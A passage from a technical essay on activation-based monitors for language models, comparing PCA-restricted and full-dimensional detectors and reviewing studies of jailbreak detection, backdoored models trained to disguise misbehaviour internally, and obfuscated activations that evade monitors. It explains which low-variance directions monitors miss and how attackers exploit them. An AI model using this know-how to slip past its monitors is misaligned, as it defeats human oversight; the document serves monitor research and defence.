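|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | Weak signal from quiet directions | Everything outside the chosen subspaces |
| Directions to which the model is sensitive | Gradient calculations for a chosen behaviour | Directions that affect other behaviours or only unusual inputs |
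| Several detectors together | A stricter threshold for each | Shifts small enough to pass all of them |
| Projecting the model's activations too | Loss of the model's ability | Attacks inside the retained subspace |

A random subspace does not favour high-variance directions, and the operator can keep it secret. An attacker who doesn't know which 100 of 4,096 dimensions the monitor reads can't confine a shift to the others, and on average the monitor picks up about 16% of the length of any shift. That is too little to detect a shift in a quiet direction. In the example with 96 loud directions, a shift of length 1 moves each random coordinate by about 0.016, while the coordinate's normal standard deviation is about 1.5. The operator could first divide each principal coordinate by its standard deviation, but that again requires estimating all the small variances. Covering every dimension would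 take 41 subspaces of this size, which would remove the saving in computation.

Random subspaces have helped detect attacks on image classifiers. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020) projected a classifier's activations into many random subspaces and recorded which class average was nearest in each. The detector flagged an image if the nearest class differed too often across subspaces. Its AUROC was between 92% and 98%, compared with 30% to 79% for competing methods, which normally learn from examples of attacks but could not do so in this test. The attackers knew the classifier but did not try to evade the detector, so the result is little evidence about adaptive attacks or the value of keeping the subspaces secret.

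A randomised method can still read much the same directions as PCA. Kaloorazi and de Lamare multiply the traffic data by a random matrix to find their subspace with less computation, and the variances they capture are very close to PCA's. Their detectors beat PCA on noisy simulated traffic, but they still favour the directions in which the data vary most.

Choosing directions by the model's sensitivity addresses the mismatch more directly. The operator picks an output that matters, such as the model's tendency to comply with a request, and computes its gradient g, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. The average of gg' over many prompts is a matrix like the covariance matrix, and its top eigenvectors are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. A small shift orthogonal to all the gradients leaves that output almost unchanged,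 so the monitor discards directions for their small effect on the output rather than their low variance.

In the worked example, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 5, this method would keep a direction close to the third, which PCA discards. The attacker's shift of 1 would be about four standard deviations from normal along that direction. Adding thousands of quiet directions that don't affect the output would not make the shift harder to detect, because the monitor wouldn't measure them.

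Choosing the output is difficult. In GPT-2, the probability of the next token was about equally sensitive to all 768 directions, so a monitor for any change in behaviour could discard very few of them. A narrower output, such as compliance, may depend on fewer directions, but then the monitor covers only that behaviour. Averaging over prompts can also hide a direction that matters for one prompt in a thousand, just as PCA can miss rare features. Some monitors instead take their directions from the difference between two versions of a model's weights, which avoids having to choose a behaviour in advance.

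Running a residual detector alongside a retained-only detector prevents an attacker from avoiding measurement by staying in one subspace. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each detector can run at 0.5%. In the example with 4,000 quiet directions, this lowers the residual detector's detection rate for a ten-standard-deviation shift from about 11% to 7%, so the combination catches fewer attacks of this kind.

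A second detector is most useful if it measures something different from the first. Huang, Al-Azzawi and Brani (2014) report in their tutorial *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* that detectors based on traffic volume and detectors based on the spread of addresses and port numbers find largely different anomalies. A port scan, for example, barely changes the volume but scatters traffic over many ports. For a language model, a text classifier that reads the answer is probably a better partner for a PCA monitor than another score computed from the same activations. Combining scores doesn't always improve detection, as ViM's poor results on medical images showed, and an attacker who knows all the detectors can optimise against them all at once.

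The last remedy, projecting the model's own activations, is the only one that removes these attacks instead of trying to detect them. But GPT-2's perplexity tripled when its middle layers kept only 99.9% of the variance. Projecting at a single layer might raise perplexity less. Along with the directions an attacker could use, it would still remove rare features, including any that the model uses to recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

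## What tests of language-model monitors show

Few experiments on language models compare monitors that differ mainly in how many directions they use. The closest is in an early account from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, of work that Johnston and colleagues later published.

### Top components against all components

The experiments used a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned to follow a faulty rule when the prompt contained certain names. Averaged over ten tasks, the full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.1%, and a version restricted to the top principal components had 79.6%. The restriction therefore raised the chance of ranking an anomalous prompt below a normal one from 13% to 20%.

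Some of the loss from PCA probably occurred on tasks where the full distance was almost perfect. The full distance scored at least 98.8% on seven of the ten tasks. If the restricted version had matched it on those seven, then given its overall average, it would have averaged only about a third on the other three, well below guessing.

The full distance performed better even though the project had too little data to estimate all the small variances well. But the size of the gap is uncertain, since Johnston and colleagues later reported only 81.6% for the full distance on Mistral.

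High-variance directions were sometimes enough to detect anomalies. EleutherAI plotted layer 16 activations on questions about city populations, and the top component clearly separated anomalous prompts from normal ones. If the components were computed from both kinds of prompt, the anomalies would have helped make that direction the top one, which would not happen in a monitor fitted only to normal prompts.

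### Detectors with every dimension also fail

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full Mahalanobis distance averaged 74.1%. Detectors of all types averaged between 89% and 97% on Llama's arithmetic tasks, but between 42% and 53% on the others.

Some of those failures are unsurprising, because on three of the tasks Llama had not learned to behave differently on the test questions. The failure is clearer on the task of judging a text's sentiment, where the detectors averaged 52.8% even though Llama did change its behaviour with the name. Nobody was trying to evade the detectors, and most of them had access to every dimension of the activations.

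The study also measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were:

separation = (distance between the two average activations)² / total variance

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the earlier example with three directions, the attacker's shift of 1 gives a separation of 1/125, or 0.008. With 96 loud directions and 4,000 quiet ones, it gives about 0.0001. A Mahalanobis distance could in principle detect a shift that small, but in practice none did. This fits the calculation that summing over thousands of directions hides a single shift, but the tasks with low separation may not have contained such a shift.

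Changing the score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score correlated at 0.97. Detectors based on attribution patching differed more, with a correlation of 0.60. Attribution patching estimates how much replacing each attention head's output would change the model's answer, so it measures the model's sensitivity as well as the activation. With the same nearest-neighbour score, it averaged 85.0% on Mistral, against 84.6% for activations, and 73.0% on Llama, against 76.2%. It sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations did not, but combining the two did not raise the average. This is only a partial test of choosing directions by sensitivity, and the results are not encouraging.

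### SALLIE with and without PCA

Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE, their detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components and with the full activation, on three models that accept both text and images. SALLIE finds the stored examples nearest to the last token's activation by cosine similarity. Its score is the share of those neighbours that are malicious, averaged over a range of layers.

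PCA neither helped nor clearly hurt when results were averaged over the other settings. For Gemma-3-4b on images, 64 components nearly tied with all 2,560 dimensions on the validation data, and cut the stored examples from 10.4 GB to about 0.3 GB. When Azov and colleagues tuned each monitor separately, they chose PCA for text and the full activation for images. They also tested settings shared by all the models, with 256 components for text and 512 for images.

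| Model and input | Components, tuned separately | Attacks detected (false alarms) | Components, shared settings | Attacks detected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 64 | 76.8% (6.0%) | 256 | 77.5% (4.3%) |
| Phi-3.5, text | 512 | 65.7% (0.5%) | 256 | 57.9% (0.5%) |
| SmolVLM2, text | 128 | 39.9% (0.2%) | 256 | 19.4% (2.0%) |
| Gemma-3, images | all 2,560 | 70.7% (0.0%) | 512 | 54.5% (0.0%) |
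| Phi-3.5, images | all 3,072 | 100.0% (10.7%) | 512 | 97.5% (0.0%) |
| SmolVLM2, images | all 2,048 | 28.2% (0.0%) | 512 | 22.8% (0.2%) |

On images, monitoring the full activation detected more attacks in all three models, but it also raised many more false alarms for Phi. On text, detection was sometimes better and sometimes worse with more components. The two sets of settings also differ in the layers and the number of neighbours, so the table can't isolate the effect of PCA.

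Even a clean comparison would say little about low-variance directions, because cosine similarity almost ignores them. The nearest examples to an activation h are those with the largest value of

h·g / ‖g‖

where g is a stored example. In the example with 96 loud directions and 4,000 quiet ones, h·g typically varies by about 980 from one stored example to another. A shift of length 1 along a quiet direction, which is ten standard deviations, changes h·g by about 0.1. A shift of length 50 changes it by about 5, so the neighbours stay almost the same. A monitor can therefore take the full activation as input and still have nearly the same blind spot as one with PCA.

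In some tests, other design choices mattered more than dimensionality reduction. Gemma's image monitor used all 2,560 dimensions of the last token's activations but missed all 140 prompt injections from one source, which were text rendered as images. It caught 76% of them when it averaged the activations over all tokens instead. Phi's monitor caught all 140 using the last token.

All the attacks came from existing public collections, and none targeted SALLIE. An attacker who did target it would have to account for several layers at once. In SALLIE's first version, the text monitor for Gemma kept 64 components at each of 17 layers, or 1,088 numbers in total. Activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so these numbers impose fewer than 1,088 independent constraints, but they are still harder to attack than 64 components at one layer.

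### Models trained to hide a backdoor

In most of these tests, the adversary is a user who writes prompts. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) studied the case where the model itself hides its behaviour. They trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, then trained them further to disguise the misbehaviour internally.

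Their monitor, SafetyNet, runs four detectors and raises an alarm if any of them does. The PCA detector measures the distance from the average normal example within the top components, so it is a retained-only score. Two autoencoders use reconstruction error, which is closer to a residual score, and the fourth detector is a Mahalanobis distance. SafetyNet mainly monitors attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others, at one layer per model, from layer 12 in Mistral to layer 21 in Qwen. Chaudhary and Barez also ran the detectors on the activations of two Llama models, with these AUROCs:

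| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 7B, disguised | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 45% | 44% | 38% | 41% |
| Autoencoder | 39% | 41% | 76% | 41% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| All four detectors | 71% | 72% | 66% | 76% |

This result is weaker evidence that PCA discards what a monitor needs than it first appears. An AUROC of 38% means that the backdoored activations tended to lie closer to the normal average than normal ones did, so the retained components did contain some useful information. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 62%. The PCA detector also differs from the Mahalanobis distance in its weighting as well as its directions, because it doesn't divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.

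The paper's figures for PCA also conflict. PCA detected 4% of backdoored Llama-3 activations according to the results behind the table, but 94.5% according to a plot elsewhere in the paper. The combined monitor has an AUROC of 100% on every model in the headline results, compared with 66% to 76% here. The comparison is too unreliable to establish how much PCA loses.

The Mahalanobis distance still detected backdoored examples after the disguise, but with many false positives. On Llama-2 it flagged every backdoored example and 25.5% of normal ones. However, the disguise did not specifically target this detector. In one experiment the attacker didn't know which detectors were in use, and in another the attacker targeted the autoencoder.

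Chaudhary and Barez argue that hiding from one kind of detector makes a model easier for another kind to catch. On Llama-3's attention patterns, such hiding raised PCA's AUROC from 47% to 84%. This is a good reason to run several detectors, but it doesn't show that they would still catch a model trained to evade all four.

### Choosing directions by something other than variance

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini don't use PCA, so they can give a large weight to a low-variance direction if it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

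Ordinary training can still favour high-variance directions. Suppose a designer fits a linear probe by least squares, with a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small. Along principal component i, the penalty multiplies the weight that the probe would otherwise have learned by

λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

With α = 1, a direction with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 1%. The penalty acts like a gradual form of PCA. The designer can avoid this by scaling the activations to unit variance along each principal component before training, so that the penalty shrinks all directions equally. Even without this step, low-variance directions keep some weight, so a large enough shift along one still changes the score.

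Labels can also guide compression. Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with other detectors, including one that uses a small neural network, trained on labelled examples, to reduce each activation to 256 numbers. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On text attacks against Gemma, the detector with the neural network scored 94%, 95% and 32% in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, while SALLIE scored 85%. Learned compression can therefore beat PCA on known kinds of attack, but it is much less stable.

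Another option is to look for directions in which new data varies more than normal data. Johnston and colleagues rescaled the activations so that normal prompts had a variance of 1 in every direction, then found the direction in which the unlabelled test prompts varied most. Their score combined the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. It averaged 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama, the best result for each model.

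The method can find a low-variance direction that PCA would discard. If a direction has a normal variance of 0.01 and half the test prompts shift by 1 along it, the shift adds 0.25 to the variance, so the rescaled variance is 26. If only one prompt in a thousand shifts, the rescaled variance is about 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error when there are thousands of directions. The method therefore suits an operator who reviews a batch of prompts containing many attacks of the same kind, but is much less useful for catching the first such attack.

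A further group of monitors takes its directions from the weights. If W₀ is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards, the singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum:

W₁ − W₀ = s₁a₁b₁' + s₂a₂b₂' + …

The vectors bᵢ are directions in the layer's input, the aᵢ are directions in its output, and the singular values sᵢ, sorted from largest to smallest, give the size of each change. A monitor can record how far normal activations extend along the top few of these directions and flag any activation that goes further.

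Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a secret trigger. The trigger may never appear in the operator's sample of normal text, so PCA could discard its direction. But if learning the response required a large change to the weights, the direction may be among the top singular vectors of that change. To compute these, the operator needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but no examples of the trigger.

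A monitor that keeps only the top singular vectors still discards a subspace, so activation shifts within that subspace don't change its score. It is also poorly suited to detecting behaviour the model could already produce before fine-tuning, because that behaviour may not be reflected in the weight difference W₁ − W₀.

### Evasion without projection

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that an attacker can make activations look benign to several kinds of monitor while the harmful behaviour continues, though this somewhat reduced performance on a complex task. If monitors that use every dimension also fail, projection can't be the only cause of failure. The success of adaptive attacks against the Gemini probes also suggests that there are other causes.

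These failures of monitors on full activations don't measure how projection changes the evasion rate. Suppose an attacker evades such a monitor 80% of the time. Adding PCA could raise that to 95%, if the discarded directions give the attacker more ways to change the activation undetected, or lower it to 60%, if PCA removes fragile directions from the monitor's input.

If attacks nearly always succeed against monitors with and without PCA, comparing success rates won't show how PCA affects robustness. PCA might still change how many attempts an attack takes, or how much evading the monitor lowers the model's performance. If evading a full monitor lowers performance on a complex task, evading one that ignores most directions might lower it less.

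No published test of a language-model monitor appears to vary only the number of components against an adaptive attacker. Azov and colleagues varied the number but had no adaptive attacker. EleutherAI compared the top components with the full activation, also without an attacker. Wen and colleagues had an adaptive attacker but tested only one number of components.

Such a test could use a small model and an existing attack. Researchers could train the same type of probe on the top 32, 128 and 512 principal components and on all dimensions at one layer, set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, and give the attacker the same number of attempts against each probe. They should also train probes on random subspaces of the same sizes. If a probe on 128 random directions were as easy to evade as one on the top 128 components, the number of dimensions would matter more than the use of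 PCA to choose them.

Wen and colleagues' probe detected 48% of adaptive attacks. If a probe that read the full activation detected 58%, researchers would need about 390 attacks on each probe to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
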